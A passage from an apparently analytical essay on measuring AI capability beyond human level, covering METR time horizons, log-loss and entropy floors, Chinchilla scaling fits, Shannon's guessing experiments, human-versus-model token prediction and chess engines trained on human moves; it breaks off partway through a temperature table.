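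But equal multiples of human time need not be equal steps for a machine. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this by estimating the difficulty of 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems and comparing each task's difficulty with its human time. Difficulty for the systems hardly rose between two and 30 minutes of human time. Elsewhere it rose about as steadily as METR's formula assumes. A system can therefore move from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

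The choice of people to time is a further source of error. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticizes METR for relying on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) indicates how much this could matter. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts at a task as exact. If those times were wrong by as much as one skilled person typically differs from another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 12 hours could be 5 or 28. Counting failed human attempts as well would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler is a pseudonym, and AI wrote nearly all the code, so these figures deserve some caution.

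An error that makes every task look 2.3 times too long leaves the ratio between two systems unchanged, but an error that varies with task length can distort it. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If so, the people who timed the easier tasks would have needed longer on the harder ones than METR recorded, and the scale would understate differences between systems at the top. Testing this would require data that METR has not published.

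Changing the tasks changes the ratios too. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The ratios of GPT-5's estimate to the other two became 2.4 and 3.6 times as large, though none of the models had changed. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

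### Where the measured hours run out

The tasks behind METR's original readings mostly took its human contractors eight hours or less, according to its February progress report (METR, 2026). After the January expansion, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. An estimate of 20 hours for a task that would take 40 is off by a factor of two, and with so few tasks of that length, a handful of such errors can change the result.

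The tasks a system completes set a lower limit on its time horizon, but METR can only set an upper limit if the system also fails some longer tasks. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could no longer put a firm upper limit on it. The estimate of about 12 hours was twice that for GPT-5.2, the previous leader, but Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the estimate literally because there were few long tasks and many of their human times were guesses.

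The next readings were hard to interpret too. METR's reading for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, which lies entirely inside the interval for Opus 4.6. The two systems attempted many of the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could separate them better than the intervals do, but it would not give a reliable ratio. METR had few tasks longer than 16 hours and called readings above that length unreliable. It examined GPT-5.6 Sol in June and got three incompatible readings.

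In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replies that METR's tasks still leave plenty of room if one demands more than 50% success. The formula partly supports his point. The example system with a 12-hour horizon reaches 80% success on 2.4-hour tasks and 95% on 24-minute tasks, and people can supply good timings for tasks of these lengths. Two systems whose 50% horizons both exceed the longest tasks may still differ at 80%.

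A stricter bar, though, compares how reliably systems do tasks that take a few hours. That matters a great deal to a company that wants to use them, but it doesn't show whether any of them could finish a six-month project. As success on short tasks nears 100%, the few remaining failures increasingly come from faulty tasks, as they did on SWE-bench Verified.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

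METR's newest results come from November. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR has added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) credits The Information with the new headline figure, which is that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

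The update extends the scale upwards, so METR can again place systems that had become too capable for the old tasks. This counters the view that human units stop working once systems pass a human baseline. But the longer the tasks, the more the scale depends on estimated times.

Being able to do week-long tasks from METR's set also doesn't mean a system can do other tasks of that length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also measures tasks by how long they would take a person, but it covers the company's real research work. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A rough logistic fit to these two figures suggests that the agents would succeed half the time on tasks of a little over two hours, just over a twentieth of a 40-hour week. Even within OpenAI, success rates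 ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for inference and serving systems.

The two sets of results may involve different models, and OpenAI estimated both the hours and the success rates itself, but these differences alone can't easily explain such a large gap. Witkin, citing METR's own account, points out that METR's original tasks were scored automatically, involved no other people or agents, and rarely penalized mistakes. Tasks that take a person the same amount of time can differ greatly in difficulty for a machine.

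To include less tidy work, METR has had to bring back human graders. Newsroom America describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Human judgment works well for grading the evaluation designs because METR's staff know what a useful evaluation looks like and the models' designs fall short of it. Once models design better evaluations than the staff can, the staff may still recognise a good one, most likely by running it, but they will find it harder to decide which of two excellent designs is better.

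### Ten thousand experts for ten years

The bar for ASI that Genewein and colleagues describe is far beyond any such test. Ten thousand experts, the low end of "tens of thousands", would work 200 million hours in ten years at 2,000 hours a year each. At $150 an hour, a rate METR assumed for skilled work in a study described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, one attempt at one task would cost $30 billion, and the result would come ten years after the system was ready to be tested.

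It is also unclear how to place this bar on METR's scale. A 40-hour week is about 12 doublings of human time above GPT-3.5's 30 seconds, and 200 million hours is another 22 above that. But METR measures how long a task takes one skilled person, and ten thousand people working for ten years are not equivalent to one person working for a hundred thousand. A large group can divide up a search through chemical compounds, but not an argument in which every step depends on the one before. Converting group hours to individual hours would require data on both groups and individuals, for tasks that both can complete.

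The 2010 cut-off is also a problem because nobody can recruit experts who know only what was known then. Historians of science might reconstruct a few cases in which a large community worked for ten years on one problem, such as a drug or a proof, but a system trained on later text would already have the answers in its training data.

### Outcomes with a scale of their own

Human comparison can still yield a ratio if the outcome is a quantity, such as money, that exists independently of the people being compared. In a further experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised £824,297 for Save the Children over seven years. Participants could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the canvassers raised giving by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3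 pence.

That is 3.2 times the canvassers' effect, which gives the distance above human level in a unit anyone can check. The ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the AI's effect is held at 21.3 pence, that range puts the ratio between 14 and 1.8. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain, with an interval of 11.3 to 18.1.

How far the AI appears to be above humans also depends on when the effects are measured. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues offered the participants a new chance to donate and detected no effect of either the AI or the canvassers. In the experiments on political attitudes, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, while the human effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4. Because that remaining human effect is indistinguishable from zero, the ratio of the AI's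 effect to it would mean very little.

This experiment shows where the claim by Genewein and colleagues is too strong. The comparison with canvassers did measure how far above people a system was, and the same design could rank two superhuman persuaders by the money each raised. That ranking would not need the canvassers, only donors, a control group and the two systems. People would still supply the outcome, as donors, but they would not need to understand how the persuasion works. The £1 limit would eventually create a ceiling, which larger sums could raise.

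Most expert work has no such outcome to count, or the outcome takes years to appear. METR has looked for one in AI research. Its "expenditure horizon", as described by The Decoder, compares how much people and AI systems have to spend to achieve the same improvement. The test case is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two of the volunteers and had an AI model estimate the work behind each record. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed.

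Six AI models then tried to improve on a March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the AI stops being the cheaper option, and METR's estimates ranged from zero to $3,300. A system cheaper than people at every budget would have no expenditure horizon. METR could still rank two such systems by the training time each saved for the same money.

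## What log-loss on human text measures

Since people wrote the text that a model has to predict, the way they write determines which predictions get the best log-loss.

### Entropy and divergence

Let P(x) be the probability that a writer's next token is x, given everything written so far, and Q(x) the probability that a model assigns to x. The model's expected log-loss on that token is −Σ P(x) ln Q(x), where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Adding and subtracting Σ P(x) ln P(x) splits it into two parts:

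−Σ P(x) ln Q(x) = −Σ P(x) ln P(x) + Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

The first part is the entropy of P, which measures how unpredictable the writer is. It does not depend on Q, so no model can reduce it. The second part is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the writer's.

The divergence is never negative. For any positive number t, ln t is at most t − 1, so Σ P ln(Q/P) is at most Σ P(Q/P − 1). This equals ΣQ − ΣP, which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The divergence is minus Σ P ln(Q/P), so it is at least zero, and it equals zero only if Q matches P for every token.

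Averaged over a whole body of text, the result is

expected log-loss = entropy of the text + divergence of the model from the text

The lowest expected log-loss a model can reach is the entropy of human text, and it reaches this only by reproducing the writers' probabilities. If people misspell a word one time in fifty, the best predictor gives the misspelling a probability of 2%. Any other probability raises the expected log-loss, even one that favors the correct spelling more.

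### When 70% of people are right

Suppose thousands of posts on a web forum answer the same chemistry question. In 70% of them the writer gives the right answer, and in the other 30% the writer makes the same common mistake. Four models predict the answers:

| Probability of the right answer | Probability of the common mistake | Log-loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.61 |
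| 90% | 10% | 0.76 |
| 99% | 1% | 1.39 |

The 70% model matches how people write, so its loss equals the entropy, −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61 nats. The 99% model has almost no loss when the writer is right, but a loss of 4.61 nats when the writer makes the mistake. Its average loss is twice that of a model that gives each answer 50%. On an exam that graded only each model's most likely answer, the last three would all get full marks.

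A model can have a low log-loss on human text without sharing people's mistakes. For example, it could assign 70% probability to a mistaken answer when predicting chemistry forum posts and still give the right answer to a user who asks for it. But knowing more chemistry than it needs to predict the posts would not lower its log-loss on them.

Knowing about the writers does lower the loss. Suppose professionals, who are right 95% of the time, write half of the posts, and beginners, who are right 45% of the time, write the rest. Overall, 70% of the posts are still right. A model that can tell from the opening words which group the writer belongs to has a loss of 0.20 nats on the professionals' posts and 0.69 on the beginners'. Its average loss falls from 0.61 to 0.44, although it has learned no chemistry. The floor therefore depends on how much of the preceding text the model can use.

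Anyone could calculate the entropy on this imaginary forum by counting the answers. But most long passages of real text occur only once, so nobody can count what usually follows them. Researchers have to estimate the entropy indirectly, from the losses of language models or from experiments with people.

### The floor in the Chinchilla scaling law

The best-known estimate from models dates from 2022. It comes from the team behind Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. The team trained more than 400 smaller models and fitted a formula to their losses:

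L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second and third terms shrink as the model and its training data grow, leaving E, which *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) calls the irreducible error. If the formula holds at any size, E estimates the entropy floor for that mixture of text, at least for models of this type.

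The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, the second term is 0.083 nats and the third is 0.163. The reducible loss is therefore about 0.25 nats, out of a total of 1.94. With ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which takes roughly a hundred times the computing power, the reducible loss falls to 0.12. The total falls by only 6%, to 1.81.

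Even a predictor at the floor would often be wrong, because a loss of 1.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 5.4, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among five or six equally likely tokens.

Most of the total loss is entropy, which no model can remove. The part that depends on the model has halved, so the 6% fall in total loss does not measure how much more capable the larger model is. The effect of a fall in loss on actual tasks is a separate question, and *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that loss can be an imperfect proxy for task performance.

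Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit. They recovered the losses from the colours of 245 points in a published chart, to a precision of about 0.01 nats. They left out five models that had seen very little data for their size and fitted the same formula to the other 240. Their constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The two versions give these losses in nats:

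| | Published constants (2022) | Refit (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Reducible loss of Chinchilla | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Reducible loss with ten times the parameters and data | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Total loss of Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Total loss with ten times the parameters and data | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The difference between the two floors is about as large as the gain the published formula predicts from the tenfold increase. The two formulas give nearly the same total loss for Chinchilla, but different estimates of how much of it a better model could remove. The published constants put the larger model's loss at 1.814, which is 0.12 nats above the published floor but slightly below the refit's floor, so under the refit even a perfect predictor could not reach it.

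The refit is probably better. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed that the fitting program stopped too early because it averaged errors instead of summing them. The published constants also imply that developers should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla was trained on 20, in line with the refit and the team's other two methods. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published formula worse still, inflating the data term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

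The refit is still uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for their floor, so a 95% interval runs from about 1.76 to 1.88, which is wider than the 0.09 nats that their formula predicts from the tenfold increase. The interval is also valid only if the formula has the right shape far beyond the data. The chart's colour scale starts at 2.00 nats, above both floors.

Later work has questioned that assumption. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula in which model size and data interact instead of contributing separate terms. On one large set of training runs, the Chinchilla formula explains 99.5% of the variation in loss and the new one 99.8%. But the new formula's error was about a third of Chinchilla's when extrapolating to larger models, and less than half when extrapolating to more data. On the most distant extrapolation, the two errors were almost equal. *Ambiguous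 Fits* (2026) examines the same difficulty, known in statistics as the "Rashomon effect", in which quite different statistical models fit the same data about equally well.

The most widely used way of fitting the Chinchilla law is to train models of various sizes with the same computing budget, fit a parabola to their losses to find the best size, and repeat this for other budgets to obtain the two exponents. This method does not estimate the floor. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in these parabola fits. The October survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still quotes the 2022 constants.

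A floor in nats per token also depends on how a system divides text into tokens. If a model's total loss on a passage is 1,000 nats, its log-loss is 2.0 nats per token when the passage has 500 tokens and 1.6 when it has 625. Researchers who compare models with different token vocabularies must therefore convert the losses to a common unit, such as bits per character.

### Shannon's guessing game

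Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the entropy of English long before language models of this kind existed. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he reasoned that anyone who speaks a language knows a great deal about its statistics without being able to state them. He asked people to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, and after each wrong guess told them the right letter. In one passage of 129 letters and spaces, the guesser got 89 right, or 69%. Most errors came at the start of a word or syllable, where more continuations were possible.

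In a second version, the guesser kept trying until the guess was right, and Shannon recorded the number of tries. Of 102 characters, the guesser got 79 on the first try and eight on the second, and needed more than five tries for only eight. The list of tries contains the same information as the text, because an identical twin who guessed in the same order could use it to reconstruct every letter. Shannon could therefore use the frequencies of first, second and later guesses to bound the entropy of the text.

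Suppose a guesser is right on the first try 80% of the time and on the second try the other 20%. At one extreme, every letter may be equally uncertain, with an 80% chance for the likeliest letter and 20% for the next. The entropy is then 0.72 bits per letter (a bit is the base-2 unit, equal to 0.69 nats). At the other extreme, 60% of the letters could be completely predictable, and the other 40% equally likely to be either of two letters. The guesser would have the same success rate, but the entropy would be only 0.40 bits per letter. The true entropy lies between these limits.

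Shannon repeated the experiment with a hundred samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and let the guesser consult a dictionary and tables of letter frequencies. With 100 letters of preceding text, the first guess was right 80% of the time. Shannon's lower and upper limits on entropy were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, compared with 3.2 and 4.0 when the guesser knew no preceding letters.

The upper limit holds for any guesser, but the proof of the lower limit assumes an ideal one. People need more tries than an ideal guesser, which raises the calculated lower limit, possibly above the true entropy. Shannon's rough calculations suggested that the limit was otherwise low enough to more than offset this increase. He also noted considerable sampling error.

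If a token has 4.5 characters on average, Shannon's limits correspond to 1.9 and 4.1 nats per token. Chinchilla's total loss is at the low end of that range by either version of its formula. The comparison is rough, because Shannon used one book and an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, while language models also predict capitals, digits and punctuation.

Shannon asked people for guesses in order, not probabilities, and then calculated the frequencies himself. His limits therefore show how predictable English is, but not what log-loss a person would get. A person's log-loss must be above the floor, because no single person knows the probabilities with which everyone else writes.

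### People against small language models

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people and models on text from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Its two experiments took the form of online games.

In the first game, 60 people guessed a passage one token at a time, seeing the correct token after each guess. The players, all paid $30 an hour, were members of a Facebook group and staff and advisers of Redwood Research, the AI safety laboratory where the work began. They made 18,530 guesses and averaged 29% correct. GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, got 56% on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, which is 1,400 times smaller, scored higher than every player.

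A few hours of practice made little difference. Seven players each made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%. Shlegeris and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2022 neuroscience study, in which the pooled guesses of 50 people about a podcast transcript were right 28% of the time and GPT-2's guesses were right 36% of the time.

These percentages are lower than Shannon's, which were for single letters. A token is usually a whole word or a large part of one, so it is harder to guess. Someone who got each letter right 80% of the time, independently, would get five letters in a row right only 33% of the time.

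The share of right guesses is a rough substitute for log-loss, which depends on the whole set of probabilities. A model assigns a probability to each of about 50,000 tokens, which no person can do. In the second game, Shlegeris and colleagues therefore asked 54 people to compare two tokens at a time, the one that really came next and one from GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. Players rated how likely a given token was to be the real one, choosing from 11 options between 1% and 99%.

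Enough of these comparisons reveal the probability a person would give to the real token. In a language with three tokens, for example, a player might consider one false token half as likely as the real one and the other a quarter as likely. The three probabilities are then in the ratio 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. Since they add up to 1, the real token's probability is 1/1.75, or 57%, and its log-loss is 0.56 nats.

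Comparing all 50,000 tokens would take far too long. For each passage, the researchers instead had GPT-2 small generate about ten rival tokens, and they weighted each comparison by one divided by the probability that GPT-2 small assigned to that rival. A token that the model rarely generates thus stands in for the many unlikely tokens left out of the comparisons. The method also treats all players as if they shared one set of probabilities, because it combines answers from different people.

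The players made 1,640 comparisons covering 120 places in the text. Their estimated perplexity was worse than GPT-2 small's. Shlegeris and colleagues call this reasonable evidence that human perplexity is high, and say they have no good way to measure it precisely.

The errors can make people look better or worse than they are. With only about ten rivals per passage, the method tends to underestimate a person's loss. In a test on language models whose true loss was known, with about 40 rivals per passage, the estimates were up to 0.5 bits too low. But misjudging one's own certainty increases log-loss. Someone who says 99% and is right 90% of the time loses 0.47 nats per question, compared with 0.33 for saying 90%. Some players found the scoring hard to understand, and all of them had only 11 options to choose from.

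### Is the comparison fair?

One objection is that the players were beginners. When people call a chess or Go program superhuman, they compare it with champions who have trained for years and beaten many other competitors. Nobody has trained like that to predict tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues partly agree. They think some people might beat GPT-2 small or GPT-Neo-1.3B with enough practice, but that even the best people would be very unlikely to beat much larger models.

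Players were also handicapped by having to guess where an unfamiliar vocabulary splits words into tokens, while models are trained on tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the data, the gap between people and models shrank considerably. They could not tell how much of the change came from removing this handicap, because the filter also removes many rare names, which models know better than people do. In the perplexity game, counting only whole words did not change the conclusion.

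Critics have also argued that people and models did not perform the same task. A model receives the text directly, but a player has to read a screen, work out a conscious guess and enter it. The human brain may well predict language much better than people can report, and perhaps only recordings of brain activity could show how well. Defenders of the comparison reply that a calculator is better than people at arithmetic even though it cannot read a handwritten sum. On this view, people and models should each use the interface that suits them and be judged by the quality of their results.

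The prediction games are weak evidence about how well the brain processes language, but much better evidence about the human baseline on log-loss, because only predictions that people report can be scored. A fairer interface and months of training could change how people rank against the smallest models, but to match GPT-3, the players would have had to nearly double their share of correct guesses.

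### Whether a judge can tell the difference

Under a rival definition, a model reaches human level when a judge can no longer distinguish its text from text that people wrote. Supporters point out that developers build language models mainly to produce text, and that a model can predict most tokens well and still be unable to keep a long article coherent.

Shen and colleagues used a version of this idea in a 2017 study, which Shlegeris and colleagues describe and criticise. People rated sentences from 0 (clearly inhuman) to 3 (clearly human). Shen and colleagues scored each language model by the ratio of its 3s to its 0s and fitted a cubic curve relating this score to perplexity. They extended the curve to the score of human writing, where it gave a perplexity of 12.

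In a 2020 presentation, Steve Omohundro compared this figure of 12 with GPT-3's perplexity of 20.5, which made people look well ahead. Shlegeris and colleagues object that the two numbers come from different collections of text, but they consider this a small problem. They think the extrapolation invalidates the estimate. The best model on the curve was a small neural network of an older type that scored far worse than the human figure, and a cubic curve can take almost any value beyond the data it was fitted to. The figure is also the perplexity a model would supposedly need to write like a person, which is different from how well a person predicts text.

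Replacing the extrapolation with a direct test would make the rival definition sounder, but the result would depend on the judge and the length of the text. If the published Chinchilla constants are right and a model's divergence is 0.12 nats per token, the total over 100 tokens is 12 nats. An ideal judge, who knew both the writers' probabilities and the model's, would typically find a human passage of that length about 160,000 times more probable under the writers'. With the refit's 0.07 nats per token, the factor is about 1,000. A human judge may notice nothing in the same passage, so a test with human judges partly measures how observant they are.

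A test of how closely a system's text resembles human writing has a maximum score, because no text can resemble human writing more closely than human writing does. A system that wrote better proofs than any mathematician might fail the test because its proofs would not look human. The test is useful for deciding whether a model can pass for a human writer, but it cannot rank systems above that point.

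Predicting text and writing it require different abilities. A person who writes "For lunch I had" needs only one sensible ending, but a predictor needs good probabilities for soup, pasta, leftovers and thousands of other endings, including rare ones. A model can lower its loss by learning the frequencies of rare names and stock phrases, which readers would not count as skill. According to Shlegeris and colleagues, GPT-2 predicted tokens better than people did but wrote less coherently.

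The models that beat people on log-loss were far worse than people at most other tasks. GPT-3, released in 2020, guessed the next token correctly nearly twice as often as the human players, yet GPT-3.5, a later and more capable model, had a time horizon of only about 30 seconds on METR's software tasks. If a developer announced today that a model predicts human text better than people do, we would learn very little about what else it can do.

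## Whether log-loss can still rank systems above human level

GPT-2 small already predicted text better than people did, so log-loss has for years ranked systems that are above human level at predicting text. Ranking two systems that both surpass people at chemistry, mathematics or some other skill is harder, but a lower log-loss on human text might still indicate which is more capable.

The claim that log-loss on human text can't rank systems above human level has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that log-loss contains no information about differences in ability above that level. The weak version is that it contains some, but too little, or too mixed up with other things, to be useful. Genewein and colleagues use the phrase "useful signal", which fits the weak version better.

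### Text that is harder to predict than to write

The strongest argument against the strong form is that predicting a text can take far more ability than writing it (Eliezer Yudkowsky, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, 2023).

One of his examples is a list that gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Somebody picks 53 and 59 and writes "3127, 53, 59". Writing the line takes one multiplication, but predicting what follows 3127 requires factoring it. Factoring a four-digit product is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to do it when each prime has 300 digits. A predictor that cannot factor the product can do little better than guess among all primes of that length, so its loss on the first prime is roughly 680 nats. If it can factor the product, the loss is at most 0.69 nats, because it only has to guess which of the two primes comes first.

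The product determines the two primes, so the entropy floor for them is close to zero, and no person could get near it. The floor is the log-loss that a predictor with unlimited computing power could reach, so it doesn't depend on human ability.

More ordinary text has the same property. Scientists report a result after running the experiment, but a model that has read only the methods section has to predict it. Suppose half of all drug trials of a certain kind succeed. A model that knows only this rate loses 0.69 nats on the word that reveals the outcome. One that is 90% sure, and right 90% of the time, loses 0.33 on average, but it may have to understand the drug better than any pharmacologist does. News reports also record events that their writers did not have to predict. And people may spend days polishing a paragraph that a model has to predict in a fixed number of computing steps per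 token.

Yudkowsky makes a similar point about mistakes. Someone can predict which errors you will make without being as error-prone as you are. An actress who plays you convincingly has to reproduce your errors, which takes a skill you don't need yourself.

One reader of Yudkowsky's argument noted that practically every task has room above human level, including chess and calculating the digits of pi. Another rejected his inference that the training task is "harder than being an actual human", but did not dispute that predicting text keeps rewarding ability beyond human level. Both sides accept that last point, and it is enough to defeat the strong form, because a system that gets better at foreseeing experiments will have a lower log-loss on reports of them, however far above people it already is.

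But superhuman knowledge lowers log-loss much less on text that records what people believed than on text that records the world. Genewein and colleagues consider a model trained only on text written before Newton, and they think it very unlikely that it would arrive at general relativity. Their question is about what training can produce. For measurement, the relevant case is the reverse, where a system that already knows modern physics has to predict those old texts. Its physics would help it predict a table of observed planetary positions. But if an astronomer had calculated the table from an older theory, the best prediction would be whatever that theory gives, including its errors.

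### How averaging dilutes the signal

Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a rare skill, such as foreseeing the result of an experiment. A new system gains 2 nats on each of those tokens, for example by raising the probability of the right token from 12% to 89%. The average log-loss over all tokens falls by 2/10,000, or 0.0002 nats. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, ten times the parameters and data would lower the loss by 0.09 nats, about 450 times as much.

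A long enough test can detect such a small difference. If the gap between two systems' losses on a single token has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, a difference of 0.0002 nats in their average losses reaches the conventional significance threshold after about 24 million tokens, the text of perhaps 200 books. The test would need to be somewhat longer because neighbouring tokens are related, but a developer could easily run it.

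The main difficulty is that the average also depends on how well a system predicts the rest of the text. Suppose commas make up 5% of the tokens, and a rival system predicts them better by 0.02 nats each. Its average falls by 0.001 nats, five times the gain from the rare skill. The rival then has a lower log-loss even though it is no better at predicting experimental results, and testing on more text makes this ranking more certain.

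Scoring only the tokens that depend on the skill restores the full 2 nats. But the test text then has to be newer than the systems' training data, or they could recite the results from memory. Somebody also has to decide which tokens count, and whatever the author wrote there is treated as correct, as in an exam with a human answer key.

Some researchers already use log-loss this way. Small models get almost nothing right on some tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming, so *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) measures how much probability they give to the reference answer. This measure remains informative when nearly every model fails.

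Log-loss works less well near the top of the scale. If a programming task has ten equally good solutions and the answer key contains only one, a system that gives all ten the same probability loses 2.3 nats, and getting better at programming won't reduce that loss. Errors in the key also distort log-loss more than they distort an exam score. Suppose each question has two possible answers and 3% of the key is wrong, as in the chemists' test. A system that gives the true answer a probability of 99% has an average loss of 0.15 nats, while one that gives it 99.9% has an average loss of 0.21, so the system that is better at chemistry gets the worse score.

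Dilution is therefore a good argument for the weak form, at least when log-loss is averaged over ordinary text. The argument is less convincing for text that reports measurements, because people record results that they do not determine.

### What human chess moves reveal about chess engines

Chess allows a direct test, because programs have been clearly superhuman at it since 2005 and people have played billions of recorded games. The moves in those games are human-made data, as sentences are.

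In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) measured how often chess programs choose the move that a human player chose in the same position. They used nine sets of games from the website Lichess, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, with about 500,000 positions in each set. The average Lichess player has a rating of 1525. They left out the opening moves, which many players memorise, and moves by players with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

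They compared three kinds of program. Stockfish searches through possible continuations, and its depth is how far ahead it may look. Leela learns by playing against itself, so versions saved at different times during training differ in strength. Maia uses the same kind of neural network as Leela, but McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained it on human games to predict the next human move. Each program matched some groups of players better than others, and the table gives its best result:

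| Program | Best match with human moves | Rating band of those players |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 11 | 40.6% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, early version (internal rating 1000) | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, middle version (2200) | 37.1% | 1100 |
| Leela, late version (3200) | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia, trained on players rated about 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
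| Maia, trained on players rated about 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

The share of matched moves is a cruder measure than log-loss because it ignores how confident each prediction was, but it still shows how unreliable human data can be as a guide to strength. It ranks the versions of Leela correctly. But Stockfish scores higher at depth 1 than at depth 5, although it plays worse, and it scores almost the same at depths 11 and 15, despite a considerable difference in strength. Both versions of Maia score higher than every other engine in the table, including engines that play far better chess.

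A developer who judges new ideas only by whether they help a program predict human moves can also reject ideas that would make it play better. Search, which means looking ahead through possible continuations, is crucial to the strength of engines like Leela. But when McIlroy-Young and colleagues added a small amount of search to Maia, its match with human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

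Strong players choose the best move more often than weak players, so their games probably contain more information about how good a program is. Stockfish at depth 15 matched the moves of players rated 1900 about five percentage points more often than those of players rated 1100. Text by experts may likewise contain more information about a system's ability than text by beginners.

In a more recent case, a network design that predicted human moves better also made a chess engine stronger. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduces a neural network that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Maia-3, the version trained on human games, predicted 57.1% of human moves in a test of 884,049 positions, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia. The same design added more than 100 rating points to Leela's strength when trained on games Leela had played against itself. Stockfish,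 by comparison, had gained about 46 points from 14 months of development. Leela went on to win three computer tournaments in which Stockfish also played.

A test on human moves would therefore have identified this design as an improvement, and the design also improved play far above human level. This is evidence against the part of the claim about innovations. A better representation of the chessboard seems to help with any task that involves one. But search helps a program win without helping it imitate people, and the same may be true of other methods that make an engine stronger than the players it learned from.

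*Matilda* (2026) calls Maia-3 the most accurate current predictor of human moves. It also reports that training a Maia model further on one person's games improves accuracy by four to five percentage points, if at least 5,000 of that person's games are available. This is nearly as large as the 5.5-point gap between the original Maia and Maia-3, and it requires no better understanding of chess. Much of the remaining improvement may come from knowing more about the players.

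### How a model can play better by predicting worse

A model that predicts people's moves does not always have to play like them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on games by weak players and got the models to play better than any of those players by sampling moves at a low temperature. A model normally picks each move with the probability it predicts. At temperature T, it first raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Any T below 1 makes the most likely move even more likely.

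Suppose three players have to choose between a good move and a blunder. They find the good move 70%, 60% and 50% of the time. A model trained on equal numbers of their games learns the average, which is 60%. The effect of temperature is as follows:

| Temperature | Chance that the model plays the good move | Log-loss on the players' moves (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.69 |
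| 0.25 | 84% | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 1.64 |

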